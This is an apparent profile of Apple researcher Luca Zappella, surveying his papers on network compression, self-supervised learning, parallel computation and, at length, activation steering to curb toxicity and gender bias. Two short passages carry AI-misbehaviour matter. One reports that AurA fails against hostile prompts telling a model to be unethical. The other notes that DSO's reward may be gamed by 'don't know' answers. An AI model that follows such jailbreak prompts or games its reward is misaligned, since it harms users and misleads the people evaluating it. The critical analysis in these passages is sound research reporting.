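Being listed last on a paper doesn't prove that Zappella managed the other authors. Researchers settle the order among themselves, and the last name may belong to a university supervisor or to the person who proposed the idea. On two steering papers from 2025, Suau is last and Zappella is in the middle, yet The Org lists Suau as a scientist and Zappella as a manager. The seven papers on Zappella's list from 2024 and 2025 have six different last authors, too many for the last author always to be the group's manager.

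### Compression, robustness and parallel computation

Five of the 15 papers are about steering language models or measuring their bias, and the other ten cover a wide range of topics. One of the five, *Is Your Model Fairly Certain?* (Wang, Sivakumar and colleagues, 2025), evaluates fairness.

The earliest, *Filter Distillation for Network Compression* (Suau, Zappella and Apostoloff, 2020), presents a method for making image-recognition networks smaller. Each layer of such a network has many filters, which respond to patterns in the image. The method records the filters' responses to a set of images and computes the eigenvalues of the responses' covariance matrix, which measure how much the responses vary along each independent direction. If a layer has 64 filters but their responses vary in only about 20 directions, many of the filters are redundant and can be removed. Zappella had spent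 much of his doctorate on a similar problem, deciding how many dimensions of a noisy trajectory matrix mattered.

Three papers from 2023 concern self-supervised learning, in which a network learns from unlabelled data. A common approach makes two altered copies of a picture, for example by cropping or rotating it, and trains the network to give them similar outputs. The network may then discard information that a later task needs, such as which way up an object is. *DUET* (Suau, Danieli and colleagues, 2023) keeps this information by arranging the output in a grid that changes predictably when the input does. *Homomorphic Self-Supervised Learning* (Keller, Suau and Zappella, 2023) shows that when a network's output changes predictably in this way, comparing parts of a single output can replace making altered copies.

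*The Role of Entropy and Reconstruction in Multi-View Self-Supervised Learning* (Rodríguez Gálvez, Blaas and colleagues, 2023) examines why this training works at all. It starts from an inequality:

I(Z₁; Z₂) ≥ H(Z₂) + E[log q(Z₂ | Z₁)]

Z₁ and Z₂ are the outputs for the two copies, and I is their mutual information, which measures how much can be learned about one from the other. The entropy H(Z₂) is high when different pictures get different outputs. The last term is high when a predictor q can guess the second output from the first. If a network gave every picture the same output, guessing would be trivial but the entropy would be as low as possible, so good training has to keep both terms high. Rodríguez Gálvez and colleagues used these terms to compare existing methods. Some methods that group images into clusters raise both terms, while others raise the second term directly and keep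 the entropy from collapsing only indirectly.

*DeepPCR* (Danieli, Sarabia and colleagues, 2023) speeds up calculations in which each step needs the result of the one before. In the simplest case a step has the form

xₜ = aₜ·xₜ₋₁ + bₜ

Putting the formula for xₜ₋₁ into the formula for xₜ gives

xₜ = aₜaₜ₋₁·xₜ₋₂ + (aₜbₜ₋₁ + bₜ)

which jumps two steps at once. A computer with many processors can do this for every t at the same time. The next round gives jumps of four steps and the one after that jumps of eight, so 1,024 steps take only ten rounds. The steps in a neural network are not this simple, so the program replaces each with a straight-line approximation, solves the whole chain, and repeats until the answer settles. Danieli and colleagues reported up to 7 times faster training for very deep networks and up to 11 times faster image generation. The method does more arithmetic in total,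 so it pays only when the chain is long and the hardware can run many operations at once.

In ParaRNN, Danieli, Zappella and others later applied the idea to recurrent networks, which had been slow to train because they read a text one piece at a time. Apple (2026) put large-scale training of recurrent networks first in its summary of the research it was presenting at ICLR.

*Understanding Input Selectivity in Mamba* (Huang, Sarabia and colleagues, 2025) is about a related kind of language model. Mamba carries a hidden state from one word to the next, much like the linear dynamical systems Zappella had fitted to surgical video, but the numbers used to update this state depend on the current input. Huang and colleagues proved that this dependence lets a Mamba layer represent sudden jumps in a signal better than an earlier design with fixed numbers, and showed how it can counteract the fading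 of old information.

Two papers deal with robustness, meaning how well a model copes when new data differ from its training data. *Interpreting CLIP* (Crabbé, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2024) compared robust and non-robust image models and found a few unusually strong features only in the robust ones. *Considerations for Distribution Shift Robustness in Health* (Blaas, Miller and colleagues, 2023) warned against the common remedy of making a model ignore traits such as a patient's age, because in medicine such traits may affect the outcome and using them can make a model more robust.

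The remaining two papers question other people's results. *Challenges of Adversarial Image Augmentations* (Blaas, Suau and colleagues, 2021) found that altering training pictures at random worked about as well as choosing the hardest alterations. *On a Spurious Interaction Between Uncertainty Scores and Answer Evaluation Metrics* (Santilli, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) found a flaw in tests of methods for measuring a language model's uncertainty. The measures of uncertainty and correctness can both depend on the length of the answer, which makes some methods look better than they are.

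### Patents and public statements

Patent Leaderboard, a website that ranks inventors, lists two patents for Zappella, both at Apple and with Suau. *Data retrieval system*, issued in November 2022, also lists Siddharth Khullar and Till Quack as inventors. *Semantic coherence analysis of deep neural networks*, issued a year later, also lists Moussa Doumbouya and Apostoloff. Judging by its title, the second patent is close to the group's research on how networks represent concepts. Neither patent is evidence that Apple uses the invention in a product.

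Zappella says little in public outside his papers. He uses his Bluesky account, lucazapp.bsky.social, mostly to announce research. In 2025 he posted about two papers on activation steering, one for the ICLR conference in Singapore and one for NeurIPS. He has also reposted other researchers' threads, including one on when image generators can combine two concepts in a picture and one on different ways to increase a model's capacity. He doesn't express a view on AI risk in these posts.

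In the short ViCOROB interview, Zappella was asked where he saw himself in ten years. He replied that he had many future Lucas in his head and couldn't say which would come true. He advised students to follow the best researchers, learn from every new culture they met, and study the basics, such as linear algebra and differential geometry.

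## Experiments on steering language models at Apple

At Apple, Zappella has worked for several years on changing what a language model writes without retraining it, though he did not lead this research. Suau was the first author of the papers that started it, and Rodríguez López was the first author of two later ones.

A language model generates text by repeatedly predicting the next token, a word or part of a word. It consists of layers of simple components called units. For each token, a unit combines numbers from the previous layer and outputs a single number, its activation. The usual way to change a model's behaviour is fine-tuning, or training it further on new examples, but this takes a lot of computing power and can damage other abilities. Activation steering instead changes some of the activations while the model runs.

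### Finding expert units

In *Finding Experts in Transformer Models* (2020), Suau, Zappella and Apostoloff looked for single units that detect a concept. They defined each concept with 100 to 1,000 sentences that contained it and a similar number that did not. Their 1,641 concepts were particular meanings of words, such as "note" in the sense of a reminder.

To score a unit, they ran the sentences through the model, recorded the unit's highest activation in each, and ranked the sentences by that number. A good detector ranks the sentences with the concept highest, and the score, average precision, measures how well the unit does this. For example, if three of five sentences contain the concept and they rank first, second and fourth, the share of sentences with the concept, counted from the top down to each of the three, is 1, 1 and 3/4. The score is the average of these, 0.92. A unit that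 ranks every sentence with the concept above all the others scores 1.

Suau and colleagues called the best detectors "expert units." The layers they examined in RoBERTa-Large had 221,184 units, and the median concept had seven units that scored at least 0.95.

They also argued that models with near-perfect detectors for more concepts do better on standard language tests. The squared correlation with test performance was 0.83 for the number of such concepts and 0.41 for model size. However, each correlation was based on at most five models, and the researchers chose the cut-off for "near-perfect" that gave the highest correlation.

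A unit can detect a concept without having any influence on what the model writes. Suau, Zappella and Apostoloff (2021), in *Self-conditioning Pre-Trained Language Models*, tested this by taking control of the units. They picked the k best detectors of a concept and held each one at a fixed value:

activation of unit m = average of its highest activations in sentences with the concept

The unit kept this value whatever the input, as if the concept were always present. With 60 units for "bird" held this way, GPT-2 Large included house sparrows in a story that began "Once upon a time". With 200 units held, about 0.05% of those examined, the text broke down into repetitions of "bird".

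In the main experiment, which was about gender, the researchers gave 1,037 openings, such as "The nurse said that", to GPT-2 Medium, a model with 345 million parameters. They measured how often it continued with "she" or "her" and how often with "he" or "his". They then held more and more expert units for "woman" or "man" at fixed values until the two kinds of pronoun were equally likely. Every opening reached this point, with a median of about 15 units for "woman" and 4 for "man".

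They checked fluency with perplexity, which measures how hard a text is for a language model to predict. A perplexity of 70 means each token was, on average, as hard to predict as a choice among 70 equally likely ones. At gender parity, the steered text had a median perplexity of 70 for "woman" and 65 for "man". Text from FUDGE, a rival method that uses a second network to adjust the output probabilities, had 85 and 83.

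The number of units needed varied between openings and was generally higher where the model was initially more biased, so no single setting would have balanced the whole model. Some stereotypes also remained when the pronouns were balanced. In one printed example, the model made the warrior a woman and then had her wish she could bear children.

The method could add a concept, but Suau and colleagues reported that setting expert units to zero was not an effective way to remove one. This was a problem for anyone hoping to stop a model from producing abusive text.

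### Damping the units that detect toxic text

Suau, Delobelle and colleagues, with Zappella as sixth of seven authors, returned to this problem in *Whispering Experts* (2024). They found that zeroing a carefully chosen number of units could reduce toxic language a little, but zeroing too many ruined the model. Their alternative, AurA, turns each unit down according to how well it detects toxic text.

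AurA scores detection with a different measure, the AUROC. Take one toxic and one non-toxic sentence at random. The AUROC is the probability that the unit's highest activation is greater for the toxic one, so a useless detector scores 0.5 and a perfect one scores 1. AurA multiplies the activation of every unit above 0.5 by

α = 1 − 2 · (AUROC − 0.5)

For a unit with an AUROC of 0.8, α is 1 − 2 · 0.3 = 0.4, so an activation of 5 becomes 2. A perfect detector's activation becomes 0, while a unit with an AUROC of 0.52 keeps 96% of its activation. The method needs no tuning, and engineers can build the multiplication into the model's weights, so the altered model runs as fast as the original.

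The researchers scored the units on 500 toxic and 2,000 non-toxic comments from Wikipedia. They then had models complete prompts from RealToxicityPrompts, a standard test set, and used an automatic classifier to rate the completions. The table compares AurA with setting units to zero, using the number of units that worked best for each model. Perplexity is measured on ordinary Wikipedia text, so a rise means the altered model has become worse at predicting normal language.

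| Model | Toxicity, original | Toxicity, AurA | Perplexity, AurA | Toxicity, zeroing | Perplexity, zeroing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon-7B | 0.382 | 0.180 | +0.52 | 0.346 | −0.01 |
| Falcon-40B | 0.395 | 0.243 | +0.24 | 0.389 | −0.01 |
| MPT-7B | 0.333 | 0.187 | +0.34 | 0.290 | +0.06 |
| Llama 2 7B | 0.379 | 0.218 | +1.98 | 0.131 | +1.94 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.380 | 0.173 | +0.72 | 0.103 | +0.54 |

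The headline result was that AurA cut Mistral-7B's toxicity by a factor of 2.2. But zeroing cut it by a factor of 3.7, with a smaller rise in perplexity and almost the same score on common-sense questions. Zeroing also removed more toxicity than AurA from Llama 2, though it lowered that model's score on the same questions by about four points. Suau and colleagues noted that Mistral has a newer internal design and left the reason for its results to further study. AurA's advantage is that it works reasonably well on every model without a search for the right number of units.

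Human annotators also rated AurA's continuations about half as toxic as the originals on average. Asking Falcon-7B-Instruct to be polite reduced toxicity by a factor of 1.28 on average, and adding AurA raised that factor to 2.35. AurA failed against some hostile instructions, mostly ones that told the model to be unethical and foolish. It can only suppress what appears in its examples, and the Wikipedia comments may not have covered those ideas. The same technique could also be used for censorship, a risk noted in the paper.

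### Moving whole distributions of activations

Many other steering methods add a fixed number to each activation. In *Controlling Language and Diffusion Models by Transporting Activations*, Rodríguez, Blaas and colleagues (2024) argued that this can push activations into ranges that did not occur in training. Zappella was the fourth of seven authors. The paper's method, Activation Transport, takes the distributions of a unit's activations for toxic sentences (the source) and for non-toxic ones (the target), then maps the first onto the second.

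Optimal transport, the mathematics of moving one distribution onto another at the lowest cost, gives a simple rule for single numbers: keep them in order. The lowest source value goes to the lowest target value, the median to the median, and so on. If both distributions are bell-shaped, with means m₁ and m₂ and spreads (standard deviations) s₁ and s₂, the rule is a straight line:

T(a) = m₂ + (s₂/s₁) · (a − m₁)

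If the source has mean 0 and spread 1 and the target has mean 3 and spread 2, then T(a) = 3 + 2a. An activation of 1, which is one spread above the source mean, moves to 5, which is one spread above the target mean. Shifting only the mean would add 3 and move the activation to 4, which is half a spread above the target mean.

Real activations are not perfectly bell-shaped, so the method sorts the two samples, pairs them in order and fits a line to the pairs. It does this one layer at a time, because a change in one layer alters what reaches the next. A strength setting λ, between 0 and 1, determines how far each activation moves:

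new activation = (1 − λ) · a + λ · T(a)

At λ = 0.5, the activation in the example goes from 1 to 3, halfway to its destination.

With full transport, the share of toxic completions fell from 4.17% to 0.56% on Gemma2-2B, a factor of 7.5, and from 5.80% to 1.35% on Llama3-8B, a factor of 4.3. AurA reduced it by factors of 2.0 and 3.1 on the same models. When another language model rated the completions, full transport reduced toxicity by factors of only about 3.2 and 2.2.

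Gemma also lost some quality. Its score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, fell from 53.1% to 51.3%, and the perplexity of the text it wrote rose from 6.7 to 8.0.

Shifting only the mean did just as well on toxicity, with 0.54% on Gemma and 1.38% on Llama, so matching the spread added no measurable benefit there. Matching the spread helped slightly on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. Llama's accuracy rose from 25.5% to 33.2% with full transport and to 32.9% with the mean shift.

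The clearest benefit was that the best strength setting was easier to predict. When Rodríguez and colleagues made Gemma write about seven chosen concepts, full transport worked best at λ of about 1, as the theory predicts, with a median success rate of 87%. The mean shift worked best at about 2.5 and an earlier method, ITI, at about 5. ITI's best setting also varied by task, so a user would have to search for it each time.

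The same technique worked on image generators. In one of them, full transport raised the share of pictures in a requested style, such as watercolour, from about 12% to 95%. It also helped with the known tendency of generators to draw things the prompt says to leave out, such as a pink elephant. According to the paper, using a straight line for each unit is a simplification, and treating units separately ignores how they vary together.

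### Training all the layers together

Activation Transport fits each layer without accounting for the effects on later layers. *End-to-end Learning of Sparse Interventions on Activations to Steer Generation* (Rodríguez, Klein and colleagues, 2025) introduced LinEAS, which also uses linear maps but trains those of every layer together. The paper later appeared at NeurIPS under a new title. Maiorca's doctoral thesis, *The Geometry of Meaning in Neural Manifolds* (2026), lists eight authors for that version, including Zappella and Maiorca himself.

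LinEAS minimises a single total over all layers and units:

loss = Σ (1/n) · [(x₁ − y₁)² + … + (xₙ − yₙ)²]

Here x₁ to xₙ are a unit's steered activations for n toxic sentences, in ascending order, and y₁ to yₙ are its normal activations for n non-toxic ones. If the steered values are 1 and 3 and the normal values are 2 and 5, the unit adds (1 + 4)/2 = 2.5 to the total. A change in an early layer affects every later term, so training can account for its effects on the whole network.

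The researchers used only 32 toxic and 32 non-toxic sentences. They compared LinEAS with Activation Transport and with fine-tuning by reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for text that a toxicity classifier classifies as non-toxic. Each cell of the table gives the percentage of toxic outputs, first on RealToxicityPrompts and then on a harder set of prompts.

| Model | Original | Activation Transport | LinEAS | Fine-tuning |
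|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-1.5B | 3.0 / 23.1 | 1.5 / 13.9 | 1.1 / 12.7 | 1.1 / 7.9 |
| Gemma2-2B | 4.0 / 13.4 | 1.6 / 7.8 | 0.7 / 4.0 | 0.8 / 3.5 |
| DeepSeek-7B | 4.3 / 18.6 | 2.2 / 11.1 | 2.3 / 12.1 | 2.0 / 5.1 |
| Qwen-7B | 3.9 / 25.2 | 2.3 / 16.0 | 1.9 / 15.4 | 1.3 / 6.6 |

LinEAS did best on Gemma, where it cut toxicity by a factor of 5.5 on the first set. On DeepSeek, it was no better than Activation Transport. LinEAS kept MMLU scores within a point of the originals and raised perplexity by less than 0.7.

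Rodríguez and colleagues wrote that LinEAS often performed on a par with fine-tuning. That is fair for the first set of prompts, but on the harder set fine-tuning left less toxicity in all four models, and less than half as much in DeepSeek and Qwen-7B. Fine-tuning had an unfair advantage because the classifier that provided its reward also scored the results. It took 99 minutes, compared with 9 minutes for LinEAS and 16 seconds for Activation Transport.

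Training the layers together allowed LinEAS to steer fewer units. With a penalty on every unit it changed, it could leave about 99% of Qwen-7B's activations unchanged and still remove roughly as much toxicity, while general performance improved slightly. LinEAS also combined concepts better than Activation Transport. When the researchers applied two separately trained concepts at once, such as "night" and "fishing", both appeared in 19% of sentences with LinEAS and 1.3% with Activation Transport. Asking for both in the prompt produced them in 17%.

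Both methods steer harmless text as strongly as toxic text. *Dynamically Scaled Activation Steering* (2025) adds a small classifier at each layer that sets the strength based on the activations it receives. Training LinEAS and the classifiers together pushed all the strengths close to 1, which makes the method nearly the same as ordinary LinEAS. An extra penalty for changing activations that didn't need steering fixed this.

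The comparisons described so far come from teams that developed the methods. Apple has released code for self-conditioning, AurA and Activation Transport, so outsiders can check the results. It is unclear whether Apple uses any of these methods in its products.

### Bias and the limits of control

In 2025, Zappella also co-wrote three papers on bias. *Is Your Model Fairly Certain?* proposes a fairness measure that accounts for a model's confidence. For example, in a sentence where a doctor gives a nurse a gift because it is "his" birthday, two models might both wrongly link "his" to the doctor, one with 95% confidence and the other with 55%. A measure that only counts errors would rate them equally, though the first has the stronger bias.

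In *Bias after Prompting* (2025), Sivakumar, Mackraz and colleagues examined whether instructions and examples in a prompt can remove bias that a model already has. They tested four models with between 7 and 70 billion parameters on 3,160 sentences that each contained an occupation and a pronoun. For each of 40 occupations, they measured how much more often the model chose the occupation when the pronoun was male than when it was female. Prompting hardly changed the pattern across occupations, with a correlation of at least 0.94 in every model. None of the prompts designed to reduce bias worked consistently.

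Average bias can fall even when a high correlation shows that its pattern stayed the same. In Llama 3 70B, a prompt without examples cut average bias from 22% to 10%. Sivakumar and colleagues also did not claim that the original bias causes the later one.

If prompts are unreliable, steering is an obvious alternative. In *DSO*, Monteiro Paes, Sivakumar and colleagues (2025) applied it mainly to models that answer questions about pictures. They showed a model a man and a woman with the same occupation and asked, for example, which one was the doctor. A fair model should pick each equally often. They averaged the absolute gap between stereotypical and anti-stereotypical answers across occupations. If they had kept the direction of each gap, a model that always preferred men, both as doctors and as nurses, could have appeared fair because the gaps cancelled out.

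Like Activation Transport, DSO changes activations with linear functions, but it learns them by reinforcement learning. An answer receives a reward of −1 if it matches the model's usual stereotype for that occupation and +1 otherwise. DSO therefore trains directly on the behaviour it is meant to change, and it limits how far the model's outputs may move from the original ones.

On Qwen2.5-VL-7B, light steering reduced bias from 25.8% to 15.4% and lowered accuracy on questions with a clear answer only slightly, from 96.5% to 95.7%. Full steering reduced bias to 8.7%, but accuracy dropped to 80.0%. On Gemma-3-12B, bias fell from 26.5% to 15.0% with no loss of accuracy.

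Bias fell most sharply in Qwen2.5-3B, a text-only model, from 60.4% to 5.9%. But the model also answered "don't know" to 45.6% of the questions that had a clear answer, up from 13.6%. The reward, as written, gives +1 to any answer other than the usual stereotype, which would include "don't know", so such answers may account for part of the improvement. The main tables compare DSO with prompting and two older steering methods, but not with Activation Transport or LinEAS. The experiments treat gender as binary and do not cover race or age.

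In January 2026, *GenCtrl* (Cheng, Amo Alonso et al., 2026) questioned the assumption behind all this work, that users can make a model produce whatever they want. Zappella was the fifth of seven authors. The paper borrows two ideas from control theory, the mathematics engineers use to steer machines. An output is reachable from a starting prompt if some series of inputs leads to it. A model is controllable over a set of outputs if all of them are reachable from every starting prompt.

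Nobody can try every input, so the paper calculates how many random ones are enough. Divide the possible outcomes, such as levels of formality, into N groups. To have confidence 1 − δ of seeing every group that comes up with probability p or more, the number of samples m must satisfy

m ≥ log(δ/N) / log(1 − p)

and also be at least N. With 10 groups, 95% confidence and p = 0.05, that means 104 samples. The formula requires no knowledge of how the model works inside.

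Cheng and colleagues found control "surprisingly fragile", with results that varied widely between models and tasks, even simple ones. They mainly tested prompting, so their results are not direct evidence against steering, although their method can evaluate steering too. The guarantee depends on which inputs they sample. An outcome that never appears among 104 random prompts is probably rare, but a carefully chosen prompt might still produce it.
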